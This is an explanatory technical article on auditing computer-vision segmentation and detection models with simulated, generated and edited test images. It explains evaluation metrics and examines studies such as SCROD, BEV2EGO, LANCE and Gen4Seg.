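# Synthetic and edited test images for finding systematic errors in segmentation and detection models

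## What segmentation and detection models do, and how average scores hide repeated failures

In computer vision, a detection model finds objects in an image and draws a rectangle around each one. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to an object or to a category such as road or sky. Both are used in automated driving, medical imaging and aerial surveying, and developers usually judge them by their average score on labelled test images. A model with a good average can still fail repeatedly on one kind of scene, such as a sports car half hidden behind another car. An ordinary test set may contain few or no such scenes.

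Researchers look for these failures with synthetic or edited test images. Some generate whole scenes to their specifications. Others change one thing in a real photograph and compare the model's outputs before and after. The model under test is called the target model, and the model or simulator that makes or edits the test images is called the generator.

### What the models return

A detector returns a list, and *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes each entry as a box, a predicted class and a confidence score for that class. A semantic segmentation model returns one class for every pixel, so two adjacent cars merge into a single "car" region. An instance segmentation model returns a separate mask for each object. A mask is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 wherever the object is and a 0 elsewhere.

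In most older models, the list of classes is fixed at training time, so a street-scene model may be able to label cars and people but nothing else. Text-prompted models instead take the class as an input. The best-known example is SAM 3, the third Segment Anything Model from Meta. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding every object in an image that matches a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returning a mask for each. Meta released an update in March 2026, and the announcement, *SAM 3.1* (Meta, 2026), still lists two limits of SAM 3: specialist terms, such as "platelet", and long phrases that describe an object by its position relative to others.

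One part of SAM 3 estimates the probability that the concept is present anywhere in the image. Other parts propose candidate objects and score each on the assumption that the concept is present. A candidate's final score is the product of these two numbers, so a candidate that scores 0.9 in an image with a presence score of 0.3 ends at 0.27, and a user who keeps only scores above 0.5 does not see it. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that SAM 3's pixel-level output responds to many concepts, while a low presence score can block every detection of the same concept. An empty result can come from a failure to locate the object or from a presence score that is wrongly low, and a tester who records only "no mask" cannot tell which.

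Text prompts also make the right answer less certain. The makers of a fixed-class dataset can specify whether "mirror" includes the frame, but a user who types "mirror" leaves this open. Some apparent failures of a text-prompted model are therefore disagreements about what a phrase means. Partly because of this ambiguity, Carion and colleagues collected annotations from three experts for part of their test data and compared each prediction with the annotation that fit it best.

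### How evaluators score them

The basic measure of agreement between a prediction and the truth is intersection over union (IoU): the area that the two share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. In terms of pixels,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP (true positives) counts the object's pixels that the model marked, FP (false positives) the pixels it marked wrongly, and FN (false negatives) the object's pixels that it missed. Suppose the true mask is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and the model predicts a square of the same size shifted two pixels to the right. The squares share 80 pixels. The prediction has 20 pixels too many on one side and lacks 20 on the other, so IoU = 80 / (80 + 20 + 20) = 0.67. A shift of a fifth of the object's width has cost a third of the score.

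The usual summary score for semantic segmentation is mean IoU. The evaluator adds up TP, FP and FN for each class over the whole test set, computes one IoU per class, and averages over the classes. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* that this pooling favours large objects. In one street-scene dataset they found a car whose front wheel alone covers about 600,000 pixels, and another car that covers about 1,000. Missing 600 cars of the smaller size would lose no more pixels than missing that one wheel. Medical imaging has the same problem. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* gives an example in which a program finds nearly all the diseased volume but misses whole lesions.

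Evaluators usually score detectors by average precision (AP). For each class, they rank all detections in the test set by confidence and go down the list. A detection is a true positive (TP) if its IoU with an unmatched real object reaches a chosen threshold, and a false positive (FP) otherwise. Real objects not yet matched are false negatives (FN). At each point in the list, evaluators compute precision, TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall, TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Evaluators often approximate it by averaging precision at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall.

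Mean AP averages AP over the classes, and commonly also over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains. The shifted square above would count as a hit at the four lowest thresholds and a miss at the other six.

*Segmentation metric misinterpretations in bioimage analysis* rescored the entries to three competitions under several interpretations of AP and related scores, and the leaderboards changed substantially. AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their values, so a model can have a high AP even when there is no sensible cut-off for its user to apply. This is why Carion and colleagues score SAM 3 only on predictions with confidence above 0.5.

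### Systematic errors

A systematic error is a failure that recurs across images sharing a describable combination of attributes. An attribute is any nameable property of an object or scene that a tester can vary, such as colour, size, position, occlusion or weather. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the traditional formal version. Let ℓ(u) be the error on an object u. A group S of objects is an "error slice" if

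E[ℓ(u) | u in S] − E[ℓ(u)] > τ,

that is, if the average error inside the group exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold τ.

This condition is too weak on its own. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, point out that anyone can satisfy it by collecting all the mistakes and calling them a group, which teaches nothing new. The group needs a description that does not mention the errors, such as "pedestrians more than 90% hidden". A developer can act on that description by collecting more pictures of such pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues add that even a describable group can show a high error rate by accident, because the sorting into groups was noisy. They say the error should also rise as objects fit the description more strongly.

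An average can hide such a group almost completely. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images, or 1%, show half-hidden sports cars, and a model is right on 95% of the other images. It would score 95% overall if it did equally well on the sports cars, and 0.99 × 95% = 94.05% if it failed on all of them. A group that makes up a share p of the test set can lower the average by at most p. If a new version of the model still fails on all 100 sports cars but improves from 95% to 96% on everything else, it scores 95.04%, slightly higher than a model that is right on 95% of both the sports cars and the other images.

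AP behaves similarly. If a perfect detector starts to miss 1% of the objects but raises no false alarms, its precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.99 and drops to 0 at only one of the 101 recall levels, so its AP falls from 1 to about 0.99. Pooled IoU can fall even less if the missed objects are small.

A model's average score can be far higher than its score on the images it handles worst. Wang and colleagues computed, for each class, the mean IoU over the 1% of images on which a model did worst. On the PASCAL Context dataset, every model scored 0% on the worst 1%, although their ordinary per-image averages ranged from 46% to 60%. Wang and colleagues selected those images by their scores, so the result does not show what the images have in common.

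Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, fixed the attributes first. They generated pictures of single cars in many combinations of size, angle, colour, car type and background colour, with 16 random variations of each. A version of the detector RetinaNet was wrong on 17% of the pictures overall, but on 100% of those showing a yellow sports car at one particular size and angle on a grey background. Its most common wrong answer for that combination was "motorcycle". A version of Faster R-CNN, another widely used detector, made no errors on the same pictures. Chance is an unlikely explanation for RetinaNet's failures, because at an error rate of 17%, sixteen independent failures in a row would have a probability below one in a trillion. The pictures probably did look like cars, since the second detector recognised them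 all. However, they showed lone cars on plain backgrounds, and the table that reports them lists combinations chosen because the detectors disagreed, so the results show that such repeated failures exist but not how common they are on a street.

Repeated failures can be limited to a very narrow range of conditions. In the same experiments, with generated street backgrounds, a third detector labelled a purple coupé "suitcase" in all 16 variations at one angle, but "car" in all 16 when the angle changed by ten degrees.

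### Making the test images

Some failures occur only with particular combinations of attributes, which is the main reason not to rely on found photographs. Six attributes with ten values each give a million combinations, and no one has photographs of them all.

The first way around this is to generate the whole scene. The tester chooses the objects, their positions and the background, and so can include combinations that rarely appear in real photos. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024), the same three researchers laid out 1,200 road scenes with two cars each and made nine images of every scene, so that a chance failure on one image would not count as a systematic error. The drawback is that the entire image is artificial.

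Editing a real photograph keeps most of the picture real and produces a counterfactual image, in which one chosen attribute or object is different and the rest is meant to stay the same. If the target model succeeds on the original and fails on the edited version, the edit is the likely cause, provided that nothing else changed. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) uses this method, for instance by moving or rescaling an object and filling in the background behind it. Testers can also combine editing with generating images from text. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), the generator first makes aerial images from text and then edits some of them to add attribute values that were scarce in the first batch.

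The generators in all of these studies use diffusion models. To train one, developers mix ordinary images with known amounts of random noise, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing part of the estimated noise each time until a clean picture remains. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so different seeds give different pictures for the same request. Stable Diffusion, which much of this work uses, runs the process on a compressed version of the image, then expands the result into pixels.

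Three additions give the tester control over the content.

Text conditioning feeds an encoded caption to the network at every pass. A common technique runs the network twice, once with the caption and once with an empty one, and amplifies the difference between the two outputs so that the picture matches the caption more closely. However, captions give poor control over geometry. When Boreiko and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees on a grey background, the orientation varied from picture to picture, and in one case the model mixed up the colours of the car and the background.

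An inpainting model receives an image with one region blanked out and fills that region to match its surroundings. Outpainting does the reverse, keeping an object such as a car and generating the background around it. The method is weakest at the object's boundary. The SCROD experiments showed that a standard inpainting model tends to extend the car beyond its original outline, so the tester's mask no longer fits the object.

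ControlNet is an additional network that conditions the diffusion model on a map, such as an edge drawing, a depth map or a segmentation mask. SCROD uses an edge map of a real car to keep the shape fixed while the caption changes the colour. In the later two-car scenes, a mask of the road keeps the cars from being placed on top of trees. ControlNet on its own tended to alter the cars' pixels, so Boreiko and colleagues combined it with an inpainting model, which kept the cars largely intact.

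### From classifiers to masks

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early version of the editing approach, applied to image classifiers, which return a single label for a whole picture. It edits photographs through their captions, because one word is easier to change than one thing in a photograph. The program writes a caption for a test image, and a language model alters one element of it, such as the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (photograph to painting, say). A filter discards alterations that affect the correct label. A diffusion model then works backwards from the photograph to a noise pattern that reproduces it, and runs forwards again with the new caption to produce the edited image. In one case, changing the huskies pulling a dog sled to schnauzers moved "dogsled" from the classifier's first answer to outside its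 top five.

Four classifiers lost between 4.2 and 8.0 percentage points of accuracy on edited versions of images from 15 ImageNet classes. As a reconstruction control, the authors passed the photographs through the generator without changing the captions. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the original, so the generation process by itself did not cause the drop.

The control does not account for wrong labels, though. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If the other 5% of labels are wrong, they could lower the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right about 85% of the time by about four points, which is nearly all of the drop for the least affected model. The individual cases in *LANCE* are therefore more convincing than the size of the average drop.

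Editing an image can invalidate detection and segmentation labels more easily than classification labels. If an edit makes a dog sled slightly larger, the label "dog sled" is still correct, but the sled's original mask no longer fits. A test of these models therefore needs edits that keep the mask or box accurate.

### The steps of an audit

A fixed benchmark, such as the COCO-O suite for detectors, tests every model on the same labelled images. In a targeted audit, the tester makes or chooses images to probe specified attributes of a specified model or use. The audit has five steps.

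1. Specify. The tester names the target model and its use, lists the attributes and their values, and decides what counts as a failure, for example no box of class "car" with an IoU of at least 0.5.
2. Make. The generator produces or edits images for the chosen combinations, with several seeds for each. Where the images are edits, the tester adds a reconstruction control.
3. Check. People or other models verify that each image shows what the tester asked for and that its mask or box is right, and they throw out the rest. The retention rate is the share that survives.
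4. Search. The tester runs the target model, compares the error in each group with the average, and spends further images on the combinations that look bad.
5. Confirm. The tester repeats the test on fresh images that played no part in the search, and then on real photographs with the same attributes, to find out whether the failure transfers.

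## Generating whole scenes with chosen objects, positions and backgrounds

### Simulators

A tester who wants full control over a scene can render it in a simulator, a program that stores three-dimensional models of streets, cars and people and computes the picture a camera would take from a chosen point. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) contains 4,850 drives in eight virtual locations, with about 2.5 million labelled frames, produced with the driving simulator CARLA.

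Numbers define the conditions of each drive. The time of day is the sun's angle above the horizon, from 90 degrees at noon to −5 degrees on a dark night. Cloudiness, rain and fog density each run from 0 to 100, and "heavy fog" means a cloudiness of 80 and a fog density of 90. The map holds 50, 100 or 250 vehicles. Sun and colleagues grouped the settings into six times of day, nine kinds of weather, three traffic densities and three pedestrian densities, which makes 486 combinations. For 4,250 of the drives, they picked one value from each group at random and kept it throughout, so each combination occurs in about nine drives on average. In the other 600, the conditions change gradually, for example from clear to foggy.

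These settings do not fix where any particular car goes. Each drive starts from a random state, and the traffic develops from there. To get a sports car half hidden behind another car, a tester has to either search the frames using the labels for each vehicle's model and whether it is partly hidden, or place the cars in CARLA directly.

The labels are exact because the simulator produces them along with the image. To colour a pixel, it must calculate which surface the camera sees there and how far away that surface is, so it can record the object's identity and distance with little extra computation. Every frame therefore comes with masks, boxes and distances without anyone tracing outlines. In real driving datasets, the cost of labelling often limits annotations to selected frames.

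Sun and colleagues trained several models on clear daytime scenes only and then tested them in other conditions. The mean AP of Faster R-CNN was 46.9% on clear days, 41.3% in rain, 21.0% in fog and 15.4% at night. The mean IoU of a segmentation model fell from 83.6% on clear days to 62.4% in fog, 54.6% in rain and 42.8% at night, so rain harmed segmentation far more than detection. These results show the effect of missing training data, but they are little evidence of where a finished model trained in all weathers would be weak.

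When Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on BDD100K, a large set of real driving images, they found similar trends and a similar ranking of models. The simulated and real results agreed less well on calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For a standard segmentation model, it was 64% in simulated rain but 8% in real rain, and 49% in simulated fog but 10% in real fog. The night figures were closer, at 65% in simulation and 49% in real images. The simulated rain and fog were evidently harsher than the real kind, at least at the strengths Sun and colleagues chose. They acknowledge that simulators are still far from a perfect representation of the real world.

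Once a simulator exists, generating more images takes little work, but adding new content takes much more because someone has to build a 3D model of each additional type of car or street. Boreiko and colleagues avoid simulators for this reason, and in later work they make the same objection to 3DB, a tool for debugging vision models with rendered objects.

### SCROD: one car, assembled in steps

SCROD, the pipeline that produced the pictures of single cars described earlier, replaces the 3D models with a chain of image generators. Its name stands for its steps, which are segment, control, rotate, outpaint and detect. Boreiko and colleagues timed each step for one image on an A100 data-centre graphics processor.

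The input is a side-view photograph of a car. The original Segment Anything Model cuts out the car in 4 seconds. ControlNet then repaints the car in 20 seconds, using its edges and a caption such as "new green sports car", and the segmentation model cuts out the repainted car.

Rotating an object would normally require a 3D model. SCROD instead uses Zero-1-to-3, a diffusion model fine-tuned on views of many 3D objects, which takes one picture of an object and generates a view of it from a chosen angle. This takes 2 seconds, and another model takes 19 seconds to raise the resolution. The tester then shrinks the cut-out car and moves it to the desired place. An outpainting model generates the surroundings from a caption in 5 seconds, or the tester puts the car on a plain background. The target detector then runs on the finished picture. The whole process takes a little under a minute.

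The tester knows where the car was placed, so the outline of the cut-out serves as the label mask, provided that the outpainting model does not extend the car. Testers can control orientation less exactly than in a simulator. Given a side view, Zero-1-to-3 has to infer what the front and rear look like, and the result changes with the seed. This is one reason to test every combination of attributes with many seeds.

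SCROD let Boreiko and colleagues take a scene that a detector got wrong and change one attribute at a time. The detector FCOS, which had mistaken a purple coupé for a suitcase, also mislabelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach. When they reduced the pictures by a factor of 4.5, it labelled the SUV "bus" in all 16 variations, but at a factor of 2 it labelled it "car" in 13 of them. A version of Faster R-CNN recognised a small brown sports car in a forest in only one of 16 pictures. In the others it missed the car or labelled it a boat, bench, bed or train.

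SCROD can place only one car in a scene, so it cannot test what happens when one car hides another. Its outpainting model also receives no information about the road, and some of the generated images show cars driving on the sea.

### BEV2EGO: from a map to a camera view

BEV2EGO, the successor to SCROD, removes both limits. Boreiko and colleagues first lay out a crossroads and the position and direction of each car on a map seen from above (the bird's-eye view, or BEV). They then compute where each car would appear to a camera at street level (the first-person, or "ego", view).

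The computation uses the standard model of a pinhole camera,

P = K(R | −RC).

C is the camera's position and R is its rotation matrix. The matrix (R | −RC) converts a point on the map into a position relative to the camera. K is a diagonal matrix with entries f, f and 1, where f is the focal length. Multiplying a point by P and dividing the result by its last coordinate gives the point's position in the image. If the camera faces straight ahead, a point X units to the right and Z units in front of it appears f × X / Z to the right of the image centre. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a car 30 units to the right appears 150 pixels from the centre when it is 100 units ahead, and 75 pixels from the centre when it is 200 units ahead.

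The formula gives a car's position, but the program has no 3D model to compute the car's appearance. Instead, it shrinks the picture of the car with distance, so a car twice as far away is half as tall. It also uses a rule of thumb to estimate how steeply the camera looks down on the car, always between 5 and 15 degrees. A simulator would not need these approximations.

The viewing angle also needs correcting. A driver passing a parked car sees its rear and then its side, although the car has not turned. Zero-1-to-3 must therefore receive the angle from which the camera sees the car. This differs from the car's own rotation by the angle between the camera's forward direction and the line to the car, which is zero only when the car is in the middle of the view. Boreiko and colleagues give the example of a car turned by 45 degrees. The camera sees it at 45 degrees when it is in the middle of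 the view, but at 90 degrees, directly from the front or rear, when it is further to the right.

In the last step, the outpainting model receives the cars and a mask of the road, and generates the rest of the scene. Boreiko and colleagues trained its ControlNet on about 5,400 BDD100K images with masks of both the road and the objects. On 120 trial scenes, they segmented the cars in the finished images and compared the new masks with the originals. They also used a question-answering model to check for an asphalt road and for cars of the right type and colour. Their combination of ControlNet and an inpainting model did best on both tests.

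### The two-car experiment

Boreiko and colleagues used BEV2EGO for the 1,200 two-car scenes mentioned earlier, and chose the contents of each at random. Each car was one of five types and one of eleven colours, and there were six possible backgrounds, including a forest, a snowy street and a highway. They placed the second car close to the first and pointed it in nearly the same or the opposite direction, so that one often hid part of the other. With nine seeds per scene, this made 10,800 images. The largest were 512 pixels wide, and the researchers reduced others to as little as 128 pixels to imitate a poor sensor. The sample still covers only a small share of the possible scenes, because angle, type and colour alone give about a thousand versions of a single car. Some testers therefore choose their combinations systematically instead of at random.

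To score the detectors, Boreiko and colleagues introduced the Mean Median Score (MMS), for which lower is better. It measures how far a detector is from being certain that the car is there. For image j of a scene and IoU threshold i, let c(i, j) be the highest confidence in "car" among all boxes whose IoU with the true box reaches the threshold, or 0 if there is no such box. Then

MMS = mean over i of [1 − median over j of c(i, j)].

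The thresholds are the ten used for mean AP, from 0.5 to 0.95. A box for a partly hidden car can match either the whole car or only its visible part.

Suppose a detector finds a car in nine images of a scene with confidences of 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.30, 0.10 and 0. The median is 0.88, so the score at this threshold is 0.12. If the boxes are accurate enough for only the five lowest of the ten thresholds, the detector scores 0.12 at those and 1 at the other five, and the MMS is (5 × 0.12 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 0.56, or 56 as a percentage. The median makes the score insensitive to occasional failures, such as the three low-confidence images here. If the detector missed the car in five of the nine images, the median would drop to 0 and the score would rise to 100.

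The table compares the scores of eight detectors with their mean AP on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that researchers commonly use to rank detectors. All values are percentages.

| Detector | Mean AP on COCO (higher is better) | MMS over all thresholds (lower is better) | MMS at IoU 0.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 31.5 |
| RT-DETR-x | 54.0 | 35.5 | 17.9 |
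| YOLOv8x | 52.8 | 46.3 | 32.6 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 35.8 | 17.6 |
| YOLOv5x | 49.8 | 47.5 | 33.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 34.0 | 11.2 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 56.4 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 64.5 | 49.5 |

YOLOv5x6 has the best average precision on COCO, more than seven points above Faster R-CNN, but it scores worse than Faster R-CNN on the generated scenes. Faster R-CNN also did better on another set of scenes with three cars, at 43.0 against 51.4. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that testers should not rely on average scores alone.

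### Does the reversal hold up?

The conclusion is sensible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, mainly because MMS uses the detectors' raw confidences. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) explains that of 100 detections with a confidence of 0.9, 90 should be correct. But *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reports that a Faster R-CNN was overconfident on COCO, while RetinaNet was underconfident because of its training method.

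Such differences affect MMS directly. If two detectors both find a car in all nine images, one with a confidence of 0.95 and the other with 0.65, their scores at that threshold are 5 and 35, although neither has missed anything. The developer of the second detector could replace every confidence with its square root, which would raise 0.65 to 0.81 and improve the score from 35 to 19. The detector's AP would stay the same because the order of the confidences would not change.

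The table fits this explanation. YOLOv8x and RT-DETR-l have almost the same AP, but their scores at an IoU of 0.5 are 32.6 and 17.6, respectively. All five YOLO models score worse at this threshold than all three of the others, which suggests that something common to the YOLO family matters, possibly the scale of its confidences. Badly placed boxes do not explain YOLOv5x6's deficit, because its gap to Faster R-CNN is 20 points at the most lenient threshold and only 12 points on average over all ten.

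MMS also does not count false alarms. It uses only boxes that overlap the real car, so a detector that reported a car with full confidence at every possible position would get a perfect score of 0, although AP would penalise it heavily.

Image size is another possible explanation, since YOLOv5x6 was trained on images 1,280 pixels wide and the test images were at most 512. The mismatch could explain why YOLOv5x6 loses most of its COCO lead over YOLOv5x, a similar model trained at a lower resolution, on the generated scenes. However, YOLOv5x did slightly worse than YOLOv5x6 there, so the mismatch probably does not explain the gap to Faster R-CNN.

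An earlier experiment by Boreiko and colleagues suggests the opposite. On the SCROD pictures of single cars against plain backgrounds, they counted wrong answers instead of averaging confidences, and found error rates of 7% for YOLOv5x6 and 27% for Faster R-CNN. Those scenes were simpler and nothing hid the cars, so the two experiments do not strictly contradict each other. A fairer comparison on the two-car scenes would set each detector's confidence cut-off so that all of them produce the same number of false alarms, and then count the missed cars.

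Comparisons within a single detector are safer, because the scale of its confidences stays the same. At an IoU of 0.5, Faster R-CNN has an MMS of 7.3 on coupés and 14.6 on sports cars. Sports cars are the hardest type for seven of the eight detectors in the table, and for five of the eight in the scenes with three cars. Faster R-CNN's MMS also differs by colour, at 26.0 on black sports cars and 7.6 on grey ones. But each of the 55 combinations of type and colour occurs in only about 40 of the scenes, so the worst will look bad partly by chance.

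In an example from Boreiko and colleagues, YOLOv5n detects a blue coupé behind a red sports car with a confidence of 32%. The confidence falls to 0 when the sports car hides slightly more of the coupé. Faster R-CNN labels a black sports car behind a green SUV, on a road near a lake, as a "boat". Either reducing the overlap or changing the colour of the car corrects the label.

### Scenes from captions alone

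SCROD and BEV2EGO place the cars in the scene, so the tester knows where they are. Newer commercial generators make realistic scenes from a caption alone, but the tester then doesn't know the cars' positions. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (July 2026) creates its test images this way. A program picks a scene type, season, weather and some vehicle properties at random, and the language model GPT-5 turns them into a caption. Google's Imagen 3 then generates a view from directly above. The researchers also tried three versions of Stable Diffusion, but these often produced unrealistic perspectives or vehicles of inconsistent size. The final set has 5,453 images and covers 304 combinations of scene, season and weather.

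The generated images come without bounding boxes, so the researchers used two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to propose the positions of the vehicles. After merging duplicates they had 53,885 boxes, and a human checker accepted only 58.5% of them. The checker did not add new boxes, so a vehicle that both models missed has no label. If the target detector finds that vehicle, the evaluation counts the detection as a false alarm.

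The researchers trained Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and ViTDet on each of three real aerial datasets and tested the nine resulting detectors on the generated images. They counted a scene type as weak for a detector if the detector's AP there was more than one point below its overall AP. Urban scenes were weak for all nine detectors, industrial scenes for seven and desert scenes for two. The agreement on urban scenes is striking because the detectors differ in design and training data, but all nine were tested against the same labels. If the vision-language models missed more vehicles in crowded city images than elsewhere, the missing labels would lower every detector's urban score.

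Tests that rely on a commercial generator are also harder to repeat. If the company changes or withdraws the model, other testers can no longer make new images the same way.

### Unusual objects on real streets

Generating only the object and leaving the street unchanged also keeps the scene realistic. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* to test open-vocabulary (text-prompted) detectors. These models were trained on so many images that it is hard to know what they have not learned.

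Mütze and colleagues made their first set of test images from LostAndFound, a dataset of street photographs with small obstacles such as toys on the road. They selected 179 photographs that each had one large enough labelled object, blanked out an oval where the object was, and had a Stable Diffusion model fill the oval with a new object. To vary the objects, they gave the model captions made of up to four random words from the dictionary database WordNet, followed by "hybrid". They generated 20 images from each photograph and removed those in which no object had appeared, which left 3,539. For another set, they asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual on a street. It suggested mostly animals and household items, such as a penguin and a sofa, which they inserted into photographs from LostAndFound and NuImages, another driving dataset.

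They tested four open-vocabulary detectors with five deliberately vague prompts, and Faster R-CNN without a prompt. The table gives the share of objects each detector missed for two of the prompts, calculated from the published counts. A detection counted if its confidence was at least 0.1 and its IoU with the labelled box was above 0.5.

| Detector | "object": real | "object": inserted | "object on the street": real | "object on the street": inserted |
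|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 14% | 16% | 9% | 26% |
| OmDet-Turbo | 15% | 25% | 30% | 26% |
| MDETR | 21% | 38% | 10% | 31% |
| YOLO-World | 88% | 89% | 26% | 49% |

Faster R-CNN missed 79% of the real objects and 38% of the inserted ones. The wording of the prompt often made a larger difference than whether the objects were real or inserted. Grounding DINO's miss rate on inserted objects rose to 54% with the prompt "something on the street".

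A detector can also achieve a low miss rate by reporting many boxes. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO produced almost ten false alarms per image, compared with about two for OmDet-Turbo. Many of these false alarms are probably not errors, since the dataset labels only a few of the many things in a street that "object" describes.

The miss rates for inserted objects are also less reliable because the evaluation uses the original object's box, which the new object does not always fill. If a detector draws a perfect box around an object that fills 45% of the old box, the IoU is 0.45 and the evaluation counts a miss. Mütze and colleagues noticed this with the animals and household items, and lowered the IoU threshold to 0.1 for a second evaluation. Their results suggest that the problem also affects the hybrid objects. With the prompt "object", the lower threshold raised Grounding DINO's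 area under the precision-recall curve from 66% to 81% on the hybrids, but only from 65% to 68% on the real objects. At that threshold, the hybrids were easier for Grounding DINO to detect than the real objects.

Mütze and colleagues mainly found that misses depend more on where an object is than on what it is. They made four versions of the LostAndFound set with different inpainting settings and counted the misses for each street scene. The counts correlated strongly between versions (0.90 to 0.96). The detector missed nothing in most scenes, but in some it missed nearly everything, whatever the object. The counts correlated less with misses of the real objects in the same scenes (0.44 to 0.61).

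Because the new objects always took the place of the old one, these counts could not separate the effect of the scene from that of the position. Mütze and colleagues therefore selected several scenes and made 2,000 copies of each, with a random object at a random place on the road. Grounding DINO's misses formed clusters. In a scene where it had usually detected objects at the original position, it often missed them in other areas, and the reverse also occurred. The clusters remained when the researchers inserted only robots into a NuImages scene, so differences between types of object cannot explain them. The clusters' positions changed with the scene, the detector and the prompt, so no fixed part of the image is a blind spot in general.

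The evidence that object type matters little is less complete. Twenty random hybrids placed at the same spot tended to be either all detected or all missed, which supports the claim, but a hybrid made from random words has no clear type. Comparing miss rates for dogs, sofas and robots at matched positions would test the claim more directly.

It is also unclear why objects are harder to detect in some positions. In a small side experiment, Mütze and colleagues replaced the objects with plain ovals. With the prompt "object on the street", Grounding DINO detected 175 of 179 white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones, a higher share than for the inserted objects. It detected only one of 16 patches copied from the road surface, and none of 21 areas where the inpainting model had removed an object and filled the gap with road. Traces of inpainting are therefore not enough to trigger a detection, but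 a shape that contrasts with the road usually is. The misses may cluster where the road's brightness or texture gives inserted objects little contrast, or where the inpainting model tends to draw them small or faint.

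## Editing real photographs while keeping the labels correct

The simplest way to edit a photograph for a test is to cut an object out of one picture and paste it into another. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos did this in *The Elephant in the Room* (2018). In one example, they pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. At many positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labeled the elephant a chair. The elephant also changed the results for objects elsewhere in the room. The detector stopped finding a cup and relabeled a chair as a couch.

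Labels are easy to keep correct in such a test because the tester knows the pasted elephant's outline and position, and the other objects keep their masks except where the elephant covers them. The main weakness is realism. A pasted elephant has hard edges, lighting from another photograph and often nothing under its feet, and a detector that misses it may be reacting to any of these. The detector's failure to find the cup after the elephant is added is harder to dismiss, because the edit did not change the cup's pixels.

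Cutting and pasting also cannot turn a red car blue or a sunny street snowy. A diffusion model can make these changes, but it redraws the picture, so the objects may no longer fit their masks.

### What edit leakage does to the score

Edit leakage is any change outside the region or attribute that the tester wanted to edit. Suppose a tester asks a generator to turn a red car blue, and the generator also makes the car five pixels wider on each side. If the car was 100 pixels wide, a target model that traces the new outline perfectly gets an IoU of 0.91 against the old mask. If the car was 20 pixels wide, the IoU is only 0.67. The tester would wrongly attribute the lower score to the model's handling of the new colour.

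Leakage can also cause real mistakes and make the intended edit look like the cause. If the road darkens when the car changes colour, the model may miss the car because of the darker road. Leakage can even hide a failure, for instance when the generator sharpens the object's edge and makes the object easier to find.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) measured the effect on chest X-rays. The researchers added signs of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) to X-rays of healthy lungs and ran a lung segmentation model on the results. They compared its output with the original lung masks using the Dice score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is closely related to IoU. The model scored 95.5% on the unedited X-rays, 80.1% after editing through the caption alone, as LANCE does, and 93.9% when masks confined the edit. Both editing methods were tested with the same diffusion model, edit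 request and segmentation model. Therefore, 13.8 of the 15.4 points lost with caption-only editing came from the editing method, which had shifted the outlines of the lungs.

### How Gen4Seg changes an object's appearance

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* introduces Gen4Seg, a pipeline that edits labelled photographs so that testers can reuse the labels. It changes an object's colour or material, or the weather or artistic style of the whole picture.

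As in LANCE, an edit begins with a caption of the photograph. The vision-language model LLaVA generates a short caption, such as "a white and red train", and the language model LLaMA 3 generates versions with one attribute changed, such as "a white and blue train". The program picks one of these versions at random.

Like LANCE, Gen4Seg then works backwards from the photograph to the noise that would produce it. A procedure called DDIM inversion finds this noise approximately. At noise level t, the compressed image z_t is a mixture of the clean image x and noise ε:

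z_t = √a_t × x + √(1 − a_t) × ε,

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. At each step, the network estimates ε from z_t, the program solves the equation for x, and it then mixes x and ε again in the proportions of the neighbouring level. Generation moves towards less noise, and inversion moves towards more.

For example, suppose one value in the compressed image is 1.1 at a level where the two weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and the network estimates the noise as 0.5. Then x = (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.0. At the next level, where the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the value becomes 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. Reversing the calculation gives 1.1 again if the network still estimates 0.5. Its estimate at the noisier level usually differs slightly, so the recovered photograph is close to the original but not identical.

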